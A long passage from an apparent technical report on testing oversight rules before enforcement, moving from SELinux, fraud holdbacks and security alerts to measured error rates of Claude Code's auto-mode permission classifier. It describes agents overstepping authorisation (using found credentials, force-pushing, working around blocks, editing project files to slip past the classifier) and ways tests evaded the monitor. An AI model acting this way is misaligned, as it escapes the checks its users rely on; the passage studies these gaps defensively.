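Universal cross-validation also tests a policy on the requests that never occurred. Suppose the training part holds eight of the 12 French approvals and the test part holds the other four. Outside the training part, the French rule permits those four requests and the four from technicians, so its precision is 4/8, or 50%. A policy that permits only French engineers, managers and secretaries also gets all four test requests right, but its precision is 100%. Ordinary cross-validation would have rated the two policies as equal.

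In the experiments, Rhapsody's policies usually authorised more than 80% of the hidden legitimate requests and almost none of the hidden denied ones. Competing methods that mined broad rules authorised more than 10% of the denied requests. Adjusting their settings brought that share close to zero, but then they authorised fewer than 40% of the legitimate ones. Xu and Stoller's algorithm, designed for fuller records, authorised almost no legitimate requests when the log was sparse.

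Universal cross-validation counts an unseen request as one that the policy should not permit, even if the organisation would have approved it. Cotrini Jimenez defends this choice by arguing that people who wrongly lose access complain to the administrator, while people with too much access have no reason to report it. The argument is weaker for an agent, which may work around a wrong denial without reporting it.

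The method also needs a complete list of possible requests. An organisation can make one by pairing every user with every permission, but nobody can list every shell command an agent might write. The owner would first have to group the commands into a manageable number of categories, for example by operation, target and whether the agent created the target. Whether a rule permits too much would depend partly on how well those categories separate safe actions from harmful ones.

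### Rules that stay in permissive mode

A trial period protects nobody if it never leads to enforcement. Android's compatibility tests give device makers a deadline. The Android Open Source Project's *Implement SELinux* explains that a device left in permissive mode fails these tests, so a maker that wants to pass has to switch to enforcing mode, whatever its developers would prefer.

Two internet standards let operators choose whether to enforce a policy or only monitor it. With Content Security Policy, a website tells browsers where they may load scripts and other content from, which limits the damage if an attacker inserts a malicious script. In report-only mode, the browser loads everything as usual and sends the site a report of what the policy would have blocked. DMARC offers a similar choice for email. A domain owner publishes a policy for messages that claim to come from that domain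 but fail authentication. The owner can ask receiving servers to take no special action ("p=none"), treat such messages as suspicious ("p=quarantine"), or refuse them ("p=reject"). Receivers can send the owner reports under any of the three settings.

Operators have reason to hesitate before enforcing a policy, because some reported failures are outside their control. A browser extension can cause a violation on a page whose code has no faults, and a mailing list can alter a genuine message so that it fails authentication. A report with no failures may never arrive, so site and domain owners have to decide in advance which failures to tolerate.

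Both standards allow gradual enforcement. A website can enforce one policy while testing a stricter one in report-only mode. The original DMARC standard lets a domain owner apply the stricter treatment to a percentage of failing messages. An agent's operator could copy either approach. Blocking a percentage of the actions that violate a rule would also show what happens after a block.

To measure how many operators reach enforcement, researchers have to follow the same domains over time. A survey taken on one day may barely distinguish a system in which half the owners never enforce a policy from one in which all of them eventually do. Suppose 1,000 domains adopt DMARC at "p=none" every month for five years. If half of them promote their policy after three months and the other half never do, 52.5% of the domains will be at "p=none" at the end. If every domain promotes its policy after 30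 months, the figure will be 50%.

A policy can also be enforced and still provide little protection. For example, a Content Security Policy that permits any script written directly into the page does little against an attacker who can write into the page. The same applies to an oversight rule whose owner added so many exceptions before promoting it that it no longer blocks anything. A company that reports how many of its agent rules are enforced should also report how many of those still catch seeded tests.

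### What carries over to agents

The practices that worked for SELinux apply to agents with little change. They include setting a date for enforcement, looking for the cause of a denial before allowing the action, and judging an exception by everything it would permit. The warning about audit2allow applies even more strongly to agents, because an agent that reads untrusted text can fill the log with actions an attacker chose.

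Agents differ from ordinary programs mainly in how they respond to a refusal. An ordinary program's code mostly determines what it accesses. If SELinux stops a backup program from reading a file, the program will fail in the same way every night or use a fallback that its developers wrote. Testers can find that fallback once and write a rule for it. An agent may work around the same refusal differently each time, so testers can't list all its fallbacks in advance.

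The EASEAndroid figures show how quickly new benign patterns can become rare in a program log. The number of correctly identified benign patterns rose from 226 in February 2014 to 330 in August, then to only 336 by December. Over those last four months, the number of malicious patterns rose by 194, from 1,988 to 2,182. These are running totals from one vendor's phones on one version of Android, but they fit the idea that normal software does a limited set of things while attackers keep trying new ones. An agent doing honest work is likely to fall somewhere between normal software and attackers, because new requests and new obstacles both lead it to new actions. A period without new patterns in its shadow log is therefore weaker evidence that the list of exceptions is complete than it would be for normal software.

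Another advantage of SELinux is that it refuses everything its policy does not allow, so a program that tries another route after a denial is still subject to the same policy. Many agent rules instead name some dangerous actions and allow the rest, so an unlisted detour succeeds. An operator can narrow this gap by running the agent's commands in a confined SELinux domain, which limits the files and devices they can reach whatever form the commands take. But SELinux decides by label, and a branch's files have the same label whether the user asked to delete the branch or the agent misunderstood the request.

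## Experience with detection rules run silently

Many security and payment-fraud teams also run a new rule silently before letting it block. Their rules target people who want to evade them, whereas SELinux mostly restricts legitimate programs. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches, while an intrusion prevention system uses the same kind of rule to drop the traffic. A web application firewall filters requests to websites, and a fraud classifier scores each payment and blocks those above a threshold.

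Operators routinely switch rules between alerting and blocking. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people who write or manage intrusion rules at nine organisations. One organisation can set each rule to alert or to drop traffic, and it moves a blocking rule back to alerting if that rule stops too much legitimate traffic. Cloudflare's web firewall for customers' sites has a "simulate" mode that runs a rule on real traffic without blocking any of it.

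### Backtests and silent runs

A backtest replays a rule over past data, usually old enough for the outcomes to be known, while a silent run applies the rule to current data in shadow mode.

Backtests use old data because labels arrive late. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, allows 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. In Manapat's example, for a model ready on December 31, the team trains on payments from January to September and validates on October's. A silent run in January would cover current payments, but the team would wait until March for most of the outcomes.

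A backtest can also make a rule look better than it is by using information that did not exist when the decision was due, such as a count of disputes that includes later ones. The fraud-detection company Sift lists "preventing cheating" and parity with the live system among the requirements for an offline experiment. In a silent run, the rule has only the data that the live system can supply at the time of the decision.

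| Problem | Backtest | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among past cases with known outcomes | reveals them | does not cover them |
| False positives on current traffic | only if traffic has not changed | reveals them, after review |
| Misses on current traffic | no | only if someone labels unflagged cases |
| Data missing or late in the live system | no | yes |
| Slow or crashing rule | only if the test measures it | yes, possibly by causing an outage |
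| Responses to being blocked | no | no |

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how an engineer released a firewall rule in simulate mode and the service went down for 27 minutes. The rule contained a text pattern that could take an enormous number of steps to check, and it used up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. The rule had passed a large set of test requests, some that the firewall should block and some that it should let through, but these tests checked its decisions and not its processor use. Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with its own staff, but its procedure let firewall rules go worldwide in seconds, even when there was no emergency.

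An oversight rule that calls a language model before every tool call carries a similar risk, because a slow reply delays the agent even when the rule's decision isn't enforced. The rule's owner should start the shadow run on a few sessions and set a time limit on each check.

Graham-Cumming writes that Cloudflare uses simulate mode to measure both false positive and false negative rates. False negatives don't appear among a rule's matches, so someone has to find the attacks that the rule missed. Some teams don't look for them. At one security provider in Vermeer and colleagues' interviews, developers test a new rule on the traffic of several of the biggest customers, and if it never triggers, they assume it is probably well written. Real attacks are too rare to count during the trial, and the developers mainly want to know that the rule won't flood the analysts with alerts. But a rule that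 can never match because of a typo would also pass this test.

Rules from outside vendors may skip the trial. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied a provider that put commercial rules straight into production because it assumed the vendor had checked them. This can fail, as in an example from the later interviews where a vendor decided to treat any use of an obsolete file-sharing protocol as malicious. Many companies still used the protocol legitimately, and the resulting alerts "broke everything".

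### Stripe's holdback sample

When a classifier blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, which is the selective-labels problem again. Stripe addresses this with a holdback sample. It lets through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and waits for the outcomes.

Manapat first considers releasing a uniform random share of the payments that would otherwise be blocked. In the example, a classifier scores a million payments and blocks those scoring above 50, except for a random 5%.

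| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Fraud made up 80% of the released payments, so the classifier's precision is about 80%. Each released payment stands for 20, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds above the threshold and, with the 10,000 below it, 90,000 in total. The classifier's recall, the share of fraud that it flags, is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, and its miss rate is 11%. With 5,000 released payments, the sampling error in recall is about 0.1 percentage points either way. To get these estimates, Stripe let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

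Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the company's classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures apply to the same million payments, there are about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrong blocks, so half the blocks would be wrong even if the classifier caught every fraud. A 5% holdback would then release only about 100 of the blocked payments, and the 95% interval for precision would run from roughly 40% to 60%.

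A uniform share also spends much of its budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises, from a fairly high value just above the threshold to perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment, the system:

1. computes the score s and looks up the release probability p, which is 1 below the threshold;
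2. draws a random number between 0 and 1, and allows the payment if the number is below p;
3. logs the score, p, the decision the classifier would have made and the decision that took effect.

When the outcomes arrive, the analyst keeps only the allowed payments and gives each a weight of wᵢ = 1/pᵢ. With yᵢ = 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimates for a rule that blocks above a threshold t are:

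precision(t) = Σ wᵢyᵢ for sᵢ > t, divided by Σ wᵢ for sᵢ > t

recall(t) = Σ wᵢyᵢ for sᵢ > t, divided by Σ wᵢyᵢ for all i

A payment with a release probability of 0.2 has a one-in-five chance of entering the data and counts as five payments if it does, so on average it counts once. This is the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, and it works here because every payment has some chance of going through.

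Manapat's worked example has four allowed payments:

| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | fraud |

The same four rows can evaluate any threshold:

| Block above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/6 = 100% |
| 50 | 5/9 = 56% | 5/6 = 83% |
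| 62 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |

Four payments are far too few to base a real decision on, but the method is the same for millions. It can also score a new classifier on the same data, whereas an ordinary live comparison needs a separate share of traffic for each candidate.

Stripe's first estimates of precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window jumped around, because a single released payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift the result as it entered or left the window. A flatter release curve reduces the jumps but lets more fraud through.

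The other problem is that payments are not independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times, and if the system draws a new random number each time, a 5% release probability gives the fraudster a 40% chance of getting through at least once. A weight of 20 is therefore wrong for the attempt as a whole. Manapat avoids this by releasing or blocking the whole payment session together. An agent that retries blocked commands creates the same problem, so its operator should also make one draw per session. A single draw makes each release more dangerous, because every flagged action in the session goes ahead.

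### When releasing a case is too dangerous

In the earlier example of an oversight rule, 50 of 500 flagged actions were harmful, each wrong block wasted 10 minutes, and each missed harm wasted 2,000. Enforcing the rule saved a net 95,500 minutes. A 5% holdback gives up 5% of that on average, or about 80 hours of work, and releases only 25 actions. If three of them turned out to be harmful, the 95% interval for the rule's precision would run from 2.5% to 31%. Stripe's method works well because the company handles an enormous number of payments and the loss on each is limited. A company with one coding agent has neither advantage, and the average loss is a poor guide to its risk if one released action could delete a production database.

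The operator can set the release probability to zero for such actions, but then the weighted estimates no longer cover them. The owner should report precision and miss rates for the remaining actions separately and find other evidence for the excluded ones.

Hand labelling is the usual substitute. Persona, an identity-verification company, proposes a framework that includes "sorted rejection labeling", which concentrates labelling effort instead of spreading it evenly. It also warns that manual labels have become more uncertain and costly as AI-driven fraud has become more sophisticated. A reviewer labelling a blocked action has to judge what would have happened, so one who misunderstands the user's request will repeat the rule's mistake.

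Operators can often make the release of an agent's action reversible, for example by backing up a branch before the agent deletes it or holding a released email for an hour before sending it. They can also send a random share of flagged actions to a person, who stops the obviously harmful ones. The outcomes of the approved actions then show how often the person was too lenient, but nothing shows how often the person was too strict.

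### How analysts handle alarms

Large organisations review alerts in security operations centres. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

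The interviews showed that this figure combines false alarms, where no security-related event took place, with benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one rule correctly identified outdated versions of Java but fired constantly because many companies knowingly kept them. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the reported false positives to benign triggers. This may partly explain why Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. Both studies rely on small groups of interviewees, so neither can establish how common that view is.

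The distinction is useful for an agent's shadow log because the two errors need different fixes. If a rule against deleting remote branches flags a command that only lists them, the owner should correct the condition. If it flags a deletion that the user explicitly requested, the condition is correct, but the rule also needs the user's request as an input.

Switching off a noisy rule may remove protection that nothing else provides. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, but the team couldn't turn the rule off. Distrust can also lead a team to leave enforcement off altogether. Before attackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, its security staff had disabled the automatic malware deletion in one of its security tools. The tool detected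 the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but nobody acted on it.

Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán analysed 130,000 rules and 62 million alerts at one provider and found that 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the alerts. Analysts considered only 1.2% of alerts worth investigating further. An owner with many agent rules can therefore start by tuning the few that flag most often, although rules that rarely flag still need seeded tests.

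*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a rule noisy, using 30 million alerts and 42 incidents from two customers of a commercial centre. Rules created more unnecessary work if they detected a stand-in for the attack instead of the attack itself, did not limit repeated alerts, or did not distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. Rules that matched a general characteristic to catch more variants of an attack also created more unnecessary work. The study measures noise much better than misses, because its evidence that the centre missed no incidents is the centre's own assurance, based on its dealings with customers.

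Analysts' workload also affects how they tune rules. In *Alert Alchemy*, all 17 interviewees judged a rule by its total number of alerts and 16 by its false positives, but only three named false negatives as a main concern. One of those three worked in incident response, which deals with the attacks that rules miss. A team that tunes an agent oversight rule from its flags is under the same pressure, because every false positive takes up someone's time right away, while a miss may never be discovered.

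Analysts' labels are less reliable than most calculations assume. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from the analysts' own security operations centre, with their usual tools and 30 minutes. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts recognised a false alarm but only one could explain it. More confident or experienced analysts did not reliably give better explanations.

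In the cases they answered, analysts recognised 19 of 23 real alarms and 41 of 46 false ones. Reviewers with those error rates would mark about 90 of the example's 500 flagged actions as harmful, when only 50 are, and would estimate the rule's precision at 18% instead of 10%. The experiment covers one centre and a handful of cases chosen to vary in difficulty, so these rates won't transfer exactly. The correct answer to one case is also debatable, because the paper's table classes it as a false positive while a footnote calls it a true alarm. The poor explanations matter for tuning because an owner who doesn't know why a flag was wrong can't write a narrow exception for it.

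### Loss of accuracy after launch

Rules go out of date as fraudsters and intruders change their behaviour. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* warns that a rule tuned to last month's attack might miss this month's. One analyst in *Alert Alchemy* estimated that 99% of the suspicious addresses in commercial rules were obsolete, and had found some three or four years old. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán found that about 23% of rules had their detection conditions changed while in use, mainly because threats had changed or the rule produced too many alerts.

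None of this measures how much accuracy a rule loses because its targets respond to it. The closest case is Manapat's, but it points to a different cause. A year after the first model, the team trained another with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and its validation results were much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the new one had no outcomes to learn from for those payments. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt but says this did not cause such a dramatic decline.

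In the example of a million payments above, if there were no holdback, the next model's data would include only the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 and none of the 80,000 easier ones. The model would look worse on that data even if fraudsters had changed nothing. With the holdback, the 4,000 released frauds, each given a weight of 20, represent the missing 80,000.

An owner who suspects that an oversight rule is decaying should therefore keep one version frozen and compare its weighted miss rate from month to month. A rise would show that activity has changed, but not that the rule caused the change. Age alone is a poor reason to delete a rule, since Teuwen and colleagues found that old rules were still important to coverage.

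### Rerunning the same agent

An agent's operator can often come close to repeating a past run by giving the same agent the same task in a copy of the environment, with the rule logging in some runs and blocking in others. A fraud team can't repeat a fraudster's purchase with the classifier switched off. In the copy, a flagged action can run to its end, which provides much of the information a holdback sample would, without the harm.

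Agents vary from run to run, so one rerun is not enough. The live log contains a single run, which was either flagged or not. If an agent tries to delete remote branches in six of 20 reruns, the 95% interval for the underlying rate of attempts is 12% to 54%.

Reruns can't fully replace live data because they don't show how often users assign such tasks, or how users and attackers change their requests once the rule is in force. An operator could use reruns for actions inside a code repository and reserve live releases for actions that would do little harm and have effects a copy can't reproduce.

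## Scoring agent rules on recorded runs

A rule's owner can score it on recorded agent calls using only the log and a set of labels, without a copy of the environment. The best-documented case is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the user's approval. Anthropic and outside researchers have tested the classifier on six sets of harmful actions, and its miss rate ranged from about 6% to 81%.

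### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run without a check. Writes and edits to files inside the project directory also run unchecked, because users can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

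The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it reads the transcript and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "allow", the call runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same transcript again and reasons before giving the final answer. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only on the few that don't.

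The transcript contains only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes tool results because they could contain text planted by an attacker. As a result, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the transcript doesn't show whether the agent found that identifier in a query result or made it up. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier less accurate on Anthropic's test set. When given only tool calls, without user messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

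### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic scored the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | 10,000 staff tool calls: wrongly blocked | 52 overeager actions: missed | 1,000 synthetic data thefts: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught. Those actions account for roughly six in ten of the final misses on that set. An owner who scores only the whole pipeline wouldn't see how many of the misses came from the second stage.

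In an overeager action, the agent is trying to do the user's task but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes any overeager action that an employee approved out of habit and nobody noticed later.

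The set is also small. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic had already used the set to tune the first stage and to choose what to leave out of the transcript, so new cases could easily produce a higher miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). That request didn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

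The false positive rate is more precise. It corresponds to about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls, with an interval of 0.29% to 0.54% if the calls are independent. Even so, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session with 200 independent checked calls is:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Real wrong blocks probably cluster, so fewer sessions would have one than if they occurred independently. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a denial. If all those denials were wrong, a rate of 0.4% wrong blocks per checked call would produce that 10% in sessions of only 26 independent calls.

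The 10,000 calls also came from Anthropic's own staff. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, so the classifier now handles requests from people who work on very different systems and may phrase things differently.

The 1,000 data thefts were generated attempts to send secrets or code to outsiders, many of them disguised. With that many cases the interval is narrow, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to the kinds of theft the generator produced. None of the three sets shows how common harmful actions are in ordinary use, so the classifier's precision can't be calculated from them.

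### A stress test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately vague requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in a simulated environment, each asking the agent to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. Some requests name the exact target, while others only hint at it, for example by saying that the stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers "could use attention". An answer key lists the targets the agent may act on for each request.

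The researchers ran Claude Code once on each request and extracted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the answer key. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed ones would move the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The revision of April 28, 2026 gives these results:

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
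|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checked by the classifier** | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| **File edits, not checked** | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| **All 253 actions** | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The classifier never received 51 (44%) of the 115 missed actions. In the simulation, files inside the project directory recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead, and Claude Code allows such edits without a check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested version 2.1.288, which still allowed them.

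The simulation makes that gap look larger than it would be for most users, because editing a file in an ordinary code repository doesn't delete anything from cloud storage. But the gap is serious for teams whose project files control live infrastructure. A rule's owner should find out which kinds of call bypass the rule before estimating its error rates, because tuning won't affect those calls.

The other 64 misses were calls that the classifier checked and allowed. Whether they were mistakes depends on the answer key. Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of what the user said, but some requests leave out a condition that the key enforces. The broadest requests say "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the key still permits only the user's own jobs.

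In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of them, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output.

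The 81% seems unfair because nobody reading the transcript could have known the rule. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked the action when the request was vague, even without a stated rule. Blocking every doubtful action would also have been a poor solution, because the classifier already blocked nearly a third of the acceptable actions it checked.

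The newer Claude Code blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 acceptable ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. Codex blocked 6 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code blocked 7 of 35. On requests like these, none of the three checkers clearly distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones.

Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier catches broad operations more often than precise ones. Its miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest selections. The evidence is weak. They say the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but they do (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), and they acknowledge that a different mix of tasks explains part of the trend.

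### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published three more comparisons when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. In the first, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to reconstruct the full table:

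| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. But the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing at stake. An engineer protecting a production database would probably do better. Because the study planted only dangerous commands, a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and there is no matching false positive rate for auto mode's 89%.

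The 17% miss rate for the 52 overeager actions may be too low, because Anthropic collected only actions that people had noticed. In the table, auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers refused but 12% of those they approved. If Anthropic had built a test set from only the commands that testers noticed and refused, it would have measured a miss rate of 4%, when the rate for all the commands was 11%.

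The second comparison was a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

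Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both held-out attacks and ones it had already seen. If the miss rate on the held-out attacks also started at 12%, the changes reported for that set would bring it to about 8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the stronger version on the same recordings.

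For the third comparison, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

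These were live sessions in which auto mode blocked actions, so the figures include what the agents did after a block. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure, so sessions with manual approval may simply have had access to more production databases.

The shares also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm is equally common in both. The bias could also favor manual mode and hide part of auto mode's advantage.

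### Why the rates differ

| Test | Source of the actions | Unit | What made an action harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | real sessions of Anthropic staff | action | someone refused or flagged it | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data theft | generated attempts | attempt | the test's design | 5.7% missed |
| Ji and colleagues | vague requests in a simulation | action that changed something | an answer key, applied by a model | 81% missed |
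| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | the same requests, newer version | call sent to the classifier | an answer key | 54% missed |
| Paid testers | planted commands | one prompt per tester | the test's design | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research | attacks inserted into real recordings | attack | the test's design | 7% missed after changes |
| Flagged live sessions | users who allowed their data to be used | session | a model's grades | serious harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |

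The mix of actions in the recorded runs affects the score most. Auto mode does best when an action is dangerous whatever the user asked for, such as sending credentials to a stranger's server. It does worst when the same command would be fine on one target but wrong on a neighbouring one. Ji and colleagues set out to create this situation, and their 142 unsafe actions were 56% of the total. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), another benchmark of vague requests, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Unsafe actions are presumably far less common in ordinary work.

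The figures also depend on the unit being counted. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent retried some blocked restarts one service at a time, so a single wrong judgement counted as several false positives. In the tester study, each person contributed one command. The session figure is the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, not the share of harmful actions that got through, so it can't be compared with the others.

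The label depends on what the user appears to have authorised. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode on chosen calls, using an instruction in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to make the agent issue each call. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user now seemed to have asked for it. Anyone who requests test actions as the user is likely to wrongly conclude that the rule catches nothing.

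*Ajar* also lost some cases because the agent didn't always issue the call it was told to make. The classifier can judge only the calls an agent issues, so its results also depend on the agent's model. This effect can be large. Of the three agents Yang and colleagues tested on the same requests, Claude Code proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex proposed 84.

The tests also covered different versions of the classifier. Anthropic's March figures and Yang and colleagues' November figures come from different models, so the seven rows don't show a trend over time.

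### Choosing a review threshold from saved runs

Replay is on firmer ground when the rule acts only after the agent has finished. Chatrath and colleagues tested their method, READY, on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent reads the patient's record and gives one of four verdicts with a stated confidence. The rule accepts the verdict if the confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The procedure was:

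1. Run each of 16 agent systems on all 750 cases, and save the verdicts and confidences.
2. Split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
3. On the first half, find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review while keeping the estimated share of correct results at least five percentage points above the target.
4. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the second half. The rule qualifies if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct results still meets the target.

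Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, whichever ones they received, instead of having clinicians review them. They set a target of 76% correct overall.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review, about a third more than Sonnet 5's 29.6%. A team comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference, which arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidences better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The reported figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

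The direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size, because each system outputs only certain confidence values, which limits the available thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence values were more informative. But Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different values and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

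GLM-5.2 was the one failure on the held-out second half. It sent 10.9% of cases to review and got an estimated 76.2% right, slightly above the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified when chosen with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. Overfitting to the first half probably explains part of that difference, but even without overfitting, a threshold chosen to barely meet a target would often fail a lower-bound test.

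Whether a rule qualifies depends heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. GPT-5.4's rule qualifies only if reviewers get at least 80.5% of their cases right, and Sonnet 5's only if they get at least 67.7%. Chatrath and colleagues publish these break-even figures, which a hospital can compare with its own staff's accuracy. For a coding agent, where people approve commands between other work, the tester study suggests that assuming 90% accuracy would be far too optimistic.

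### Fitting a guard to its reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens when reviewers disagree and get tired. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and Turan replayed the saved scores at every threshold.

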